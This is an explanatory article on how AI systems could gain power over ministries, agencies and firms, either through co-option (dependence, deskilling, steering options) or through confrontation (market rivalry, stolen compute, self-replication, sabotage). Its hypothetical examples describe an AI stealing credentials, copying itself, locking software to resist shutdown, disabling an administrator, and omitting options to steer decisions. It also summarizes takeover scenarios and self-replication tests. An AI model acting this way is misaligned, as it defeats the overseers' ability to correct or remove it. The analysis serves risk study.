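# Co-option and confrontation: two routes by which AI systems could gain institutional power

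## What are co-option and confrontation?

Co-option and confrontation are two routes by which AI systems could gain power over firms, government agencies and militaries. In co-option, an AI system gains power from within an institution, through tasks and permissions that the institution grants because the system is useful. In confrontation, it gains power despite institutions' resistance, through rivalry, unauthorised acquisition of resources, sabotage or force. Researchers who study how people might lose control of advanced AI have described both, mostly under other names and often as successive stages of a single scenario.

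Suppose a defence ministry installs an AI system that plans the movement of fuel, ammunition and spare parts between its depots. For a year the ministry's planners check every schedule. The schedules are better than their own, so they spend less time on each check, and the ministry lets the system place small orders by itself and then large ones. Planners retire and the ministry doesn't replace them. In the fifth year a general wants fuel to go north, the system's plan sends it east, and nobody left at the ministry can work out what a different plan would disrupt. The general gives way to a system that has done only what the ministry permitted.

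In a second ministry, the planners have kept their skills. The same system copies the password of a maintenance account there, uses the account to rent computers outside the ministry's network, and runs a second copy of itself on them. When administrators notice and start to cut off its access, it locks the ordering software at forty depots until they stop. The general gives way here too, and the fuel goes east. The two ministries end up in much the same position, so the distinction between co-option and confrontation is about how a system gained its power, not how much it has.

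### Power over an institution

An institution is a lasting organisation with its own rules, budget and authority, such as a ministry, a bank or an army. Institutional power is the ability to decide what an institution does. An AI system could have some forms of this power but not others.

Formal authority is the right to make decisions under an institution's own rules. An AI system would have it only if somebody changed those rules, for instance by letting the system approve contracts without a human signature. Practical control is the ability to determine what the institution does, regardless of the rules. A general may still sign the fuel orders, but if the staff cannot draw up an alternative to the system's plan, the system has practical control. A narrower power, which may be enough in a war, is the ability to block decisions. If no convoy can leave without a schedule from the system,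 the system can stop a delivery by withholding the schedule, even if it cannot choose what the ministry does instead.

An AI system can hold any of these kinds of power without using it. For four years the system's plans happened to match the general's wishes, so nobody could have told from the fuel deliveries alone who was in charge. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power that AI systems merely hold from power that they exercise. Bales thinks it fairly clear that AI systems would hold power over people once they were capable and numerous enough, ran crucial military and economic systems, and used that position to gain wealth and political power. He finds it harder to say whether they would use that power against people.

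The two routes differ in whether the AI system has permission, though some cases are awkward to classify. Suppose the logistics system exaggerates its own accuracy and the ministry widens its remit as a result. This is co-option, though dishonest, because an official with the authority to widen the remit did so. If the system forges the official's approval, that is confrontation, because nobody granted the wider remit. Stealing computing time is also confrontation, even if no one notices or resists, because the ministry would have refused if asked.

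### Speed, intent and who holds the power

Co-option will often be slow and confrontation sudden, but the definitions don't require this. In the first week of an invasion, a ministry might connect a barely tested system to every depot, send its planners to the front and stop keeping manual records. If within a month the ministry could not supply its army any other way, that would be fast co-option. Slow confrontation is easiest to imagine in a market. A haulage company run by AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running code or sending messages) might undercut the ministry's contractors for ten years and buy their warehouses as they fail. The government might try twice to keep the company out of defence work, but eventually have nobody else to buy from. This would be confrontation, even though no one broke into anything, because the contractors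 and the government resisted throughout.

An AI system can take either route without intending to gain power. It can become indispensable, meaning that removing it would cause more disruption than those in charge will accept, even when they have reason to remove it. The gradual disempowerment thesis holds that humans could lose influence in this way, step by step, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any AI system planning it. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could also make itself indispensable deliberately, for example by writing its schedules in a format that only it can read. Confrontation can also happen without a goal that concerns power. A system instructed to keep deliveries punctual might disable the account of an administrator who is about to shut it down for maintenance, because a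 shutdown would make the deliveries late.

Power that appears to be an AI system's may belong to the people who control it. Most AI systems have a vendor, the company that supplies the system and can change or withdraw it. If the ministry cannot work without the system, and the vendor can redirect the system with an overnight update, then much of the power over the ministry belongs to the vendor and the system itself may have none. Similarly, a single deputy minister might write the system's instructions and use it to bypass every colleague. People can also direct a confrontation. For example, a general who commands a fleet of AI-controlled drones and turns them on the cabinet is using them to carry out a coup. It becomes clearer who holds the power when the parties disagree. If the vendor and the deputy minister both want the fuel to go north and both try to change the plan, but the fuel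 still goes east, the power is the system's own.

### Selznick's co-optation

Sociologists used the term "co-option" earlier, usually spelled "co-optation", for nearly the reverse process. Philip Selznick introduced the concept in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the US federal agency responsible for dams, electricity and fertiliser production in the Tennessee river valley. He used it for the process by which an organisation takes new people or groups into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. The reference entry *co-optation* lists the usual grounds for admitting an outsider: elite status, specialist knowledge, or a potential ability to threaten the organisation's essential commitments.

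The TVA was a federal body in a region with strong local interests. Its leaders adopted a doctrine of working through state and local agencies, and they gave the valley's agricultural establishment a role in making policy. The agriculturalists had close contact with farmers and with the Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' organisation, so including them protected the agency from opposition it might not have survived. But they also won concessions and steered the programme away from its original goals.

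Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders visible positions, such as seats on a committee, and they mostly share public responsibility for its decisions. In informal co-optation, the organisation lets a group that already has real power in its surroundings influence what it does, often without announcing it. The TVA's arrangement with the farm interests was informal co-optation, which is why it changed policy.

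*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early years and of Selznick's book, argues that New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination" were central to the agency's growth from a First World War munitions plant into the largest electric utility in the United States. If that account is right, the textbook example of co-optation also involved a good deal of confrontation. Later evidence better supports Selznick's narrower claim that partners can alter an organisation's purposes. O'Toole and Meier, in *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, analysed performance data from 500 organisations over five years and concluded that individual members of a public body's network can bias its actions towards its more advantaged clients. *New Organizational Leadership*, which deals with states and international bodies that co-opt NGOs and private standard setters, adopts Selznick's point that co-optation can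 unintentionally shift leadership from one organisation to another.

When an agency adopts AI, the agency appears, at the start, to be absorbing the AI. It takes in specialist knowledge from outside, which is one of the standard grounds for co-option. But the analogy with Selznick's case is loose, because a ministry installs logistics software to get work done, and the software has no local supporters and poses no threat that admitting it would defuse. The vendor is closer to Selznick's outsider, since it has its own interests and can withdraw. The research on networks also concerns partners with interests, so it applies more safely to vendors than to software.

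Which side adapts to the other after adoption is a better guide to who is absorbing whom than the moment of adoption. As long as the ministry rewrites the system's instructions and narrows its access whenever the two disagree, the ministry is absorbing the system. Once the ministry starts relabelling stock, rearranging depots and retraining staff to make the system's forecasts come out right, the system is partly absorbing the ministry. Both can happen at the same time. In Selznick's terms, an AI system that has the title of "chief planning officer" but is routinely overruled by its human colleagues has been through something like formal co-optation, and it has little power. The system in the fuel example may have more power without any title.

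### Takeover, disempowerment and loss of control

Since about the end of the 2010s, researchers have described several scenarios for AI takeover, in which, roughly, AI systems with goals that are bad by human standards come to make the most consequential decisions about the future. The scenarios differ mainly in how suddenly AI capabilities grow, whether one system or many take over, and what has gone wrong with the systems' goals. The contrast between co-option and confrontation is a separate distinction, but how suddenly capabilities grow strongly affects it.

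If capabilities jump within days or months, a system may be able to defeat all opposition before anyone can respond, so the scenario needs very few assumptions about how society behaves. If capabilities grow over years, the scenario needs an explanation for why people keep deploying dangerous systems despite accidents and warnings. The usual explanation is competitive pressure, because whoever holds back falls behind. In these slower scenarios, people give the systems their initial power, so nearly all of them begin with co-option. They end in quite different ways, as a comparison of five well-known examples shows.

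| Scenario | How the systems first gain power | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box", the classic story of a single superintelligence | It escapes, or its makers release it, after a sudden jump in capability | One system overpowers the world from almost nothing |
| "Flash economy" (Andrew Critch) | Several systems become superintelligent within months and take over production in whole industries | By the second year people depend on the machine economy and can no longer oppose it |
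| "What failure looks like", part 1 (Paul Christiano) | Firms and states delegate more and more work | No open takeover; human influence fades |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (Christiano) | The same delegation, with small disasters that people patch one by one | Systems seize the sensors and feedback by which people judge them, and disempower or kill those who could interfere |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 (Christiano) | Delegation to systems that behave well while they are weak | Systems break away during a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack |

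In Critch's scenario, co-option happens quickly and becomes impossible for people to resist. Christiano's three scenarios all begin with delegation, but only the one without an open takeover relies on co-option to the end. In that scenario, the AI systems need no special ability to overpower anyone. In the scenario with the seized sensors, they do need that ability, but less of it than a lone superintelligence would, because they already run factories and drones by then. A period of co-option therefore reduces the ability needed for a later confrontation. These scenarios are imagined, and the number that take a given route is not evidence that the route is likely.

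Bales uses "takeover" more narrowly, for AI systems that actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He sets aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power, or where widespread AI makes the world too complex for people to steer. By this definition, the ministry that gradually came to rely on a harmless planning system has lost power but has not suffered a takeover.

His main argument is that people conflate two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, while power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and the like help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek power-to, but one party's gain in power-to need not be another's loss. A researcher who cures a cancer, for example, becomes richer and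 also makes other people more capable. Anyone who argues that powerful AI would leave humans powerless must also show that the systems would acquire power over people, or that they would gain or use their power-to at people's expense.

Even power-over can be harmless, as when a basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its good. Bales uses "domination" only for power-over that is illegitimate, and adds two other ways people could lose out: incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a decent daily life, and disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Co-option is hard to place in this scheme. The defence ministry consented to every step, which looks like legitimacy, but nobody there consented to the steps as a whole. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he says one plausible factor is whether its holder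 could use it against the interests of those subject to it. By that standard, the ministry's permission for each step would not be enough to make the logistics system's power legitimate.

Bales also notes that the argument for human disempowerment is most straightforward if force is the best way for AI systems to obtain human labour and remove human threats. He doubts that it always would be. People would retaliate, with the help of any AI systems they still controlled, and if there were many AI systems, people might find allies among them. Trade could take fewer resources than force, as it often does between nations. The argument also needs AI capabilities to fall in a middle range, which he calls a "Goldilocks zone", where a system is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. AI systems might instead gain power peacefully,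 through economic levers and social manipulation, but Bales observes that anyone who argues this needs to explain why and how it would happen. The missing explanation is largely an account of co-option. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he regards the likelihood of takeover as unsettled.

The closest official counterpart to this contrast is the distinction between passive and active loss of control in the first International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop exercising real oversight, because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to check, or because they have come to trust the systems.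 In active loss of control, AI systems work to undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown.

Passive loss of control is close to co-option without intent, and most confrontation would count as active loss of control. The two distinctions don't match when a system deliberately makes people rely on it. This is active because the system works to undermine human control, but it is also co-option because the system has permission and meets no resistance. Institutional power can also fall well short of loss of control. For example, a ministry that could replace its logistics system in six months, but only by giving the army a bad winter, can still clearly regain control. If the minister won't accept the bad winter, the system stays in place and keeps sending fuel east.

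## How can being useful to an organisation become power over it?

An organisation that can get something it needs from only one source has to keep that source happy. Sociologists built a theory of power on this observation in the 1960s and 1970s. They had people and departments in mind, but much of the theory also applies to AI systems. It explains how an agency could come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody there would dare switch it off. It is harder to say whether the system itself would then have power over the agency, because the advantage might go to its vendor or to nobody.

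### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group. "X has power" is an empty statement until somebody adds over whom. His theory starts from one equation:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B depends more on A the more it cares about the goals A helps it reach, and less the more easily it could reach them another way. The drawbacks of the alternative also matter. An employee with a second job offer depends less on her employer, unless the second job is four hours from home. Emerson left it as an empirical question how need and alternatives combine into a number, so his equation shows whether power rises or falls, but not by how much.

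Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. This power becomes visible only when A demands something that B doesn't want to give. Dependence usually runs both ways, and he called the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage. Two parties who need each other badly may strongly influence what the other does, even if neither has an advantage.

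In Emerson's theory, one person can gain power over another without anyone scheming. He imagined two children who are each other's only playmates and take turns fairly. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. Emerson predicted that the child with two playmates would slowly come to dominate her first friend, without any of the three necessarily understanding why.

The weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. It can want less of what the stronger side provides, or find another source. It can give the stronger side a reason to value the relationship more, which Emerson thought people usually do by granting status. Or it can join with others in the same position, so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. Emerson distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values until giving way no longer hurts.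 Suppose a benefits agency that has always prized face-to-face interviews adopts an AI system that cannot conduct them, and gradually decides that the interviews were never worth much. The agency becomes more comfortable with the arrangement but remains as dependent on the system as before.

### The maintenance men

Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, asked why some departments have more say than others of the same rank. They traced a department's power to a combination of three things: it copes with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other departments, it is central to their work, and the organisation would find it hard to replace. Their example, as quoted in KBManage's *Strategic Contingency*, is an engineering department that repairs breakdowns. The engineers have power because they get the machines running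 again, since merely facing uncertainty gives a department no power.

The team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which they chose because every site had the same few, easily understood departments. In 1989, Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the project had produced clear results. He also thought the paper was popular because it stated the intuitively obvious in a usable form, which seems about right.

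This idea came from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who began to survey tobacco factories in 1956, according to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024). Rules in these factories settled almost everything, including who did which task and who moved to which job, but they could not settle when a machine would break down. When one did, production workers and their supervisors had to wait for the maintenance men to repair it, which gave the maintenance men power over the workshop that their formal rank didn't explain. *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of Crozier's 1964 book on bureaucracy, describes the lower supervisors in the same factories as barely involved in their work and often without strong opinions about it.

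Crozier concluded that the more tightly an organisation regulates itself, the more power goes to whoever controls the few remaining uncertainties. He added that experts keep this power only as long as nobody can reduce their task to rules. If the maintenance men's knowledge had fitted into a manual, a manager could have given the manual to somebody else.

By this reasoning, machines long seemed unable to gain such power. Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, held that those who control the crucial uncertainties get the upper hand, and that problems without uncertainty could be left to automatic devices. This describes a payroll computer fairly well. But institutions can now give AI systems work that calls for judgement, such as deciding whether a claimant's account of an injury fits the medical records, and nobody can write down in full how the system reaches its answer.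 Such a system copes with uncertainty, and its task is hard to reduce to a manual. On these two of the three counts in Hickson's theory, it resembles the maintenance men more than the machines they repaired. The third, centrality, depends on how much other work the institution routes through it.

### From adoption to dependence

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a day and employs 500 caseworkers, who each decide 20. The agency buys an AI system that drafts the decisions, and the caseworkers check and sign them. The system is now central to the agency's work but has no power over the agency, because the caseworkers could go back to deciding claims themselves the next morning.

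The agency then stops replacing people who leave, so it has fewer caseworkers. Those who stay also get less practice, because they see only the odd cases that the system sets aside. The drop in staff numbers is easy to see, but the loss of skill may stay hidden until somebody has to work unaided. Léna Masson and Anne Dietrich, writing in the French management journal Gérer & Comprendre (2024), traced a gradual decline of maintenance skills in one high-risk organisation between 1980 and 2020. Most of that period came before AI systems of the present kind, so the case is weak evidence of how fast AI would erode a caseworker's skill. To measure that, the agency would have to test its caseworkers on deciding claims unaided before it adopted the system and again a year later, then compare the results with those of an office that had not adopted it.

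Redesigning the process around the system may matter more than either loss. The agency can replace its four-page form with a request for three years of bank records, which the system can read in seconds. Legislators can write eligibility rules with 300 variables, because the system can apply them. The agency closes its regional offices. After that, even 500 skilled caseworkers could not immediately take the work back, because the job they knew no longer exists. A training course can restore skills in months, but bringing back the old process would take new forms, new offices and perhaps a new law.

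Review also becomes less thorough. Suppose 40 caseworkers remain and each check takes half as long as a full decision. If they did nothing else, they could check 1,600 claims a day, about one in six. They will probably check fewer, and more quickly, since most of the drafts are fine. Over-reliance means accepting an output that a proper check would have rejected, and checkers will find it hard to tell from justified trust. When they find fewer errors, either the system has improved or the checkers have got worse, and managers will be tempted to assume the system has improved. The agency could find out by slipping claims with known errors into the pile. If it doesn't, it comes to resemble what Crozier called a bureaucratic organisation, one that cannot correct its behaviour by learning from its errors.

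Over time, an institution stands to lose more money, time and performance if it takes an AI system out of use. When these losses would be high, the system, or whoever controls it, can block a decision to replace it.

To gain practical control, the system also has to influence which options the agency's leaders see. Suppose the director wants fewer wrongful refusals and asks for proposals. Her policy staff have shrunk as well, so the system analyses the refusals, estimates what each remedy would cost and drafts a paper with three options, all of which leave its own role unchanged. She can choose freely among the three, but the paper omits a fourth, hiring 200 caseworkers for the hardest claims, and nobody around her knows enough about the caseload to suggest it. Musselin reports that Crozier found a similar problem among staff at the Paris postal cheque centre, where the people who made decisions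 lacked the information they needed and the people who had it had no interest in passing it on. An AI system might leave out the fourth option for a more mundane reason, such as having data only on the agency's current process.

None of these steps makes the next one inevitable. The agency could adopt the system and keep its staff, or lose staff and keep a process that people can follow. The sequence is plausible because each step saves money in the year the agency takes it, while the difficulties appear only if someone later wants to remove the system.

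### A backlog of 276,000 claims

Taking the system out of use would quickly create a backlog. At their old pace, the 40 remaining caseworkers can decide 800 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, so the agency would fall behind by 9,200 claims a day. After 30 days, 276,000 people would be waiting. In general, the backlog equals the number of days the system is out of use multiplied by the gap between the claims that arrive each day and those the agency can still decide. All the figures here are invented for illustration.

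| What the agency has kept | Claims it can decide per day | Backlog after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 caseworkers | 10,000 | 0 |
| 250 caseworkers | 5,000 | 150,000 |
| 40 caseworkers | 800 | 276,000 |
| 40 caseworkers and a second system that can decide 6,000 claims | 6,800 | 96,000 |

The backlog also remains after the system returns. If the system can then decide 12,000 claims a day and 10,000 new ones keep arriving, the agency needs another 138 days to catch up. To avoid falling behind in the first place, it would have to find 460 trained caseworkers at once, and its former caseworkers have been doing other jobs for years.

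Loss of skill barely changes the total. If the 40 caseworkers are so out of practice that they work at half speed, the backlog reaches 288,000, only 12,000 more than at full speed. In this example, skill matters mainly for noticing that something is wrong with the system and that removing it is worth considering. An agency could therefore keep its few remaining experts well practised and still be unable to act on what they find.

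The figure of 276,000 also doesn't account for the caseworkers' ability to choose which claims to handle first. If 800 of the day's claims come from people who will otherwise miss a rent payment, the caseworkers can take those first and let the rest wait. Removing the system would still be unpleasant, but it would no longer threaten to make people homeless. Sorting claims by urgency in advance makes an agency less dependent, in Emerson's sense, even with the same staff and software, because it needs less from the system during the month without it.

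### Firms, agencies and militaries

Removing an AI system harms each kind of institution differently. A firm mostly loses sales, so its owners can estimate the loss in money and compare it with the price of a replacement. A firm can usually change supplier without a public tender, but it could go bankrupt during the change, which gives its managers a strong reason to delay.

Claimants can't leave a benefits agency for a competitor, which protects the agency but puts them at greater risk. The burden of removing an AI system falls on claimants, who had no part in the decision to adopt it, and the agency then faces court cases and angry constituents. Purchasing rules can also make it slow to replace the system. However, a legislature can pay for caseworkers who are idle most of the time, as it already does for firefighters, and no rival will undercut the agency for keeping them.

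How much a military loses by removing an AI system depends on what an enemy is doing. In peacetime an army might go without a planning system for a month and lose little except convenience, but removing it during an offensive could lead to deaths within hours. Secrecy also limits the alternatives, because only vendors with security clearance can offer a replacement. But armies rehearse the loss of equipment, which few offices do. A headquarters that plans one exercise in four without its AI system learns how much it depends on the system before losing it in a real operation, and keeps some officers who know how to do the work.

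### "Takeover Not Required"

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends this reasoning from single institutions to whole societies. MIRI wants governments to stop AI development before systems become too powerful to control, though the essay belongs to a series in which each piece represents only its authors' views. The essay argues that superintelligent systems, which would far outstrip people in all intellectual work, are likely to end up in control of important parts of the economy and infrastructure without any hostile act, because people will gladly give them control and then miss any brief chance to take it back. Readers who find this far-fetched tend to assume that people would keep AI out of crucial systems, or else supervise it, remove it or shut down whatever it runs in time. The essay's argument against these assumptions has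 four premises.

People connect the most capable system to whatever it can improve. In 2016, Google used a DeepMind AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and people soon come to expect gains like that. Engineers now build processes that assume AI will be available, much as architects assume an electricity supply. Since no clear line separates today's systems from a superintelligence, the first system able to threaten humanity will probably already run much of the economy. This prediction is less certain than the pattern of adoption behind it, which is hard to dispute, because a developer could keep its most capable system for internal use, and then the most powerful system would not be the most widespread.

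The essay argues that organisations that closely supervise their AI systems will lose to those that trust them blindly. It imagines two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows the recommendations, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earns far more. The essay adds that a superintelligence is meant to solve problems people can't, so they should expect not to understand some of its plans. Trading suits the argument unusually well because speed is so valuable there. The example also assumes that the system already reliably outperforms human traders, which somebody has to establish by checking. The benefits agency has no competitor, so its thin review is a choice about budgets.

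The essay argues that a shutdown needs more agreement than people can reach. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights. The essay compares this with a proposal to turn off the internet for three days to avert a disaster that half the public doesn't believe in. It grants that a threat to survival would motivate people more than a tribute, but only if they share a belief in the threat. This argument is persuasive for a shutdown across many countries but applies much less to a single institution. The director of the benefits agency needs her minister's support and a tolerable plan for the backlog, but not the agreement of Europe, Russia and China.

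Finally, it always seems either too early to remove a system or too harmful. Today's systems are too weak to threaten humanity, and experts will disagree about whether future ones can. Meanwhile, a hospital that uses AI to save 200 lives a week instead of 100 cannot return to its earlier methods without letting 100 more patients die each week. This example reflects how people judge losses, and it closely fits the growth of the claims backlog. But the essay's claim that going backwards is never acceptable is too strong. Aviation authorities ground whole types of aircraft after crashes, at great expense to airlines and passengers. They can do so partly because the danger is clear by then and other aircraft are available. With a subtly misaligned AI system, the danger might not be clear and there might be no substitute.

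These premises imply that people could remove a dangerous system at many points, but that nobody should expect them to unless they first build institutions that can coordinate the removal. The argument explains well why removal gets harder, though it includes no measurements of skill loss or removal costs, which would determine how long removal stays feasible. It is less convincing about what the systems gain. The essay deliberately leaves aside how AI systems would acquire goals of their own, so the step from "people cannot remove it" to "it can commandeer what it runs" relies on arguments made elsewhere.

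### Who ends up with the power?

An agency that cannot manage without AI may still be able to manage without any particular AI system. MIRI's essay concedes that AI makes switching easier, because it can convert old data and rebuild old software in the background. If three vendors sell equally good claims systems, the agency needs one of them but depends hardly at all on which. Emerson's remedy of finding another source works in the example above, where a second system able to decide 6,000 claims a day cuts the backlog from 276,000 to 96,000.

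A second system helps only if the agency has tested it on real claims and given it access to the records before it is needed, rather than just signed a contract for it. If both systems come from the same vendor, or learned from the same data, they may share the fault that made the agency want to switch. Switching from one AI system to another also doesn't return any work to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, see the danger in the replacement of people by AI in general. So the objection answers the claim that an agency will be locked into one system, provided that the agency pays for a working alternative, but it doesn't address the agency's dependence on AI as a whole.

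The vendor may also hold the bargaining power, since it can redirect the system with an update. When the claims system fails, the agency's staff can only wait for the vendor's engineers, who are in much the same position as Crozier's maintenance men. Each year, the vendor can raise its price to just below what it would cost the agency to remove the system. The agency has some power in return if it provides a large part of the vendor's income, and several agencies have more if they negotiate together.

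In most current arrangements, the power that comes from an AI system's usefulness seems to lie with the vendor. That would change if the vendor lost the ability to correct the system, or came to depend on it as heavily as its customers do. Suppose the vendor's own engineers use the system to write and test its updates. Like other organisations that depend on the system, the vendor would then find it hard to remove and would review little of its work, and might not be able to direct it despite owning it. If an agency runs its own copy on its own servers, the vendor can't withdraw the service, but the agency must then be able to correct the system itself.

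Even so, an organisation's dependence gives an AI system power only if the system can use it. The maintenance men knew what they wanted and could hold out for it. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, tested a related refinement of Hickson's theory with 54 administrators at five universities. In her version, how much power a unit gains from coping with uncertainty and being hard to replace depends on whether it controls what others need. The data supported this only in part, and a sample of university administrators is weak evidence about software. Deliberate takeover has a stricter condition. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* counts a system as taking part in a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to one. A claims system that only decides claims does not meet this condition, however much the agency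 depends on it.

A system that did have goals of its own could exploit the agency's dependence by refusing to work, but that would look like a fault and bring in the engineers. It could instead use a subtler method that Crozier describes among French civil servants, who have long followed every rule to the letter until the office stops functioning. A claims system could flag 9,000 claims a day for human review, each with a defensible reason. If caseworkers got through 800, another 8,200 people would join the queue every day. But to gain anything beyond delay, the system would have to let somebody know what would make it stop, and bargaining with its users would give them a strong reason to remove it despite the expense.

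Steering decisions carries less risk of exposure than making demands. A system that drafts an agency director's options can leave one out, or estimate its cost at the top of the plausible range, without demanding anything she could refuse. To do this on purpose, it would need an aim that stayed the same across thousands of separate tasks and a fair idea of what the director would accept. If it lacked either, its omissions would follow no plan. The agency could still drift into decisions nobody had wanted, and the director would lose some of her power without the system gaining it.

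## How could an AI system gain power against the resistance of institutions?

An AI system that officials refuse to admit, or try to remove, needs resources that those officials don't control. It could earn them by running a business, take them without permission, or use sabotage and force against anyone who withholds them. Each of these forms of confrontation is more openly hostile than the one before, and each requires different capabilities.

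| | Market rivalry | Unauthorised acquisition | Sabotage or force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Rents it openly | Steals it, or rents it under a false identity | Needs sites that survive a shutdown of the known ones |
| Income | Sells to willing customers | Steals it, or earns it through false accounts | Needs reserves, since banks would freeze known accounts |
| Human helpers | Needs a founder, employees and lawyers | Needs a few, mainly to pass identity checks | Needs allies with access to buildings, weapons or officials |
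| Physical supply | Buys from ordinary suppliers | Relies on electricity and machines that others maintain | Needs power, parts and repairs throughout the conflict |
| Main obstacles | Rivals with similar AI, licensing, company law | Identity checks, security staff, the size of AI models | Discovery, armed forces, dependence on human workers |

### Competing for customers

A business run by AI agents could gain power by charging less than its rivals. Suppose an ordinary haulier charges £100 for a job and spends £85 on lorries, fuel and drivers and £10 on managers and office staff, which leaves £5 for the owners. If software does the office work for £1 and no owner takes a profit, an AI-run rival can charge £86 for the same job. The gap could be much wider in fields where office work makes up most of the cost, such as insurance.

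But the ordinary haulier can buy similar software. Its costs then fall to £86 as well, leaving it behind only by the owners' £5 and the time its managers spend approving decisions. An AI-run firm can therefore count on a large lead only while its rivals are slow to adopt AI, or while its system is better than any they can buy. Rivals that catch up will have handed most of their own office work to AI, which is how co-option begins.

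Even a large lead doesn't give power over a government, which can hire other hauliers until few are left. Long before then, the government can refuse licences, bring an antitrust case or pay other hauliers to stay in business.

The law is another obstacle because AI systems are not legal persons. A program cannot own a lorry, sign a lease or sue a customer who doesn't pay. A human could own a company on the program's behalf, but could also sell or close it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that software could run a company with no human owner.

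His technique uses the limited liability company (LLC), a type of US company whose owners, called members, can set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC and writes into the agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program determines. The founder then gives up membership, and nobody takes their place. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains that this might work because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the state of an algorithm. The program never becomes a legal person, but the company already is one and owns the lorries.

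US statutes often dissolve a company that has run out of members. One model law does so after 90 consecutive days, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). New York's statute allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets. Some critics expect courts to block memberless companies run by software anyway, because they stray too far from legal experience or because judges will fear a robot takeover. Bayern responded to these critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). According to *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021), any existing person or company can use the technique, however unintelligent the software. Bayern added in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge Blog, 2021) that regulators could hardly prevent it, since organisers can choose among so many jurisdictions and methods.

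If Bayern is right, the law is a weaker barrier than it looks, although he grants that lawyers can dispute everything in law. But his argument is about whether such a company can exist and who controls it internally. To trade, it also needs a bank account, and the bank will ask who is behind the company. A legislature could require every company to name a human who answers for it. The technique also needs a willing founder to give the software a company before it can compete with other people's companies.

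It is becoming easier for software to make payments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that tools published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly allowed agents to trade and transfer assets, while others only let them read and analyse data.

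### Taking computing power, money and copies

An AI system that can't earn the resources it needs might steal them, and could then run copies of itself on stolen computers. Each copy needs the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It also needs hardware to run on, and it has to keep running after people start looking for it.

AISI tests these abilities with *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing copies elsewhere and keeping them running. The first five models AISI tested could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread by themselves and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks at banks and similar businesses and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that these models posed no credible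 threat of self-replication.

Models have since improved. AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 task families, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access. AISI still thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

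A 60% success rate on separate tasks implies a much lower rate for the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real system could retry a failed stage, which would raise the figure unless the failure had alerted somebody. AISI designed the tests mainly to support the inference that a model that fails at the parts would probably fail at the whole process. Success on every part is weaker evidence, because the model may still be unable to combine them.

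In 2026 researchers began to test the whole process. Palisade Research, a US group, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba break into computers, copy themselves and attack further machines from the new copies (Euronews, 2026). Palisade had planted security flaws in those computers. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. Moving that much data through a monitored network would probably attract attention.

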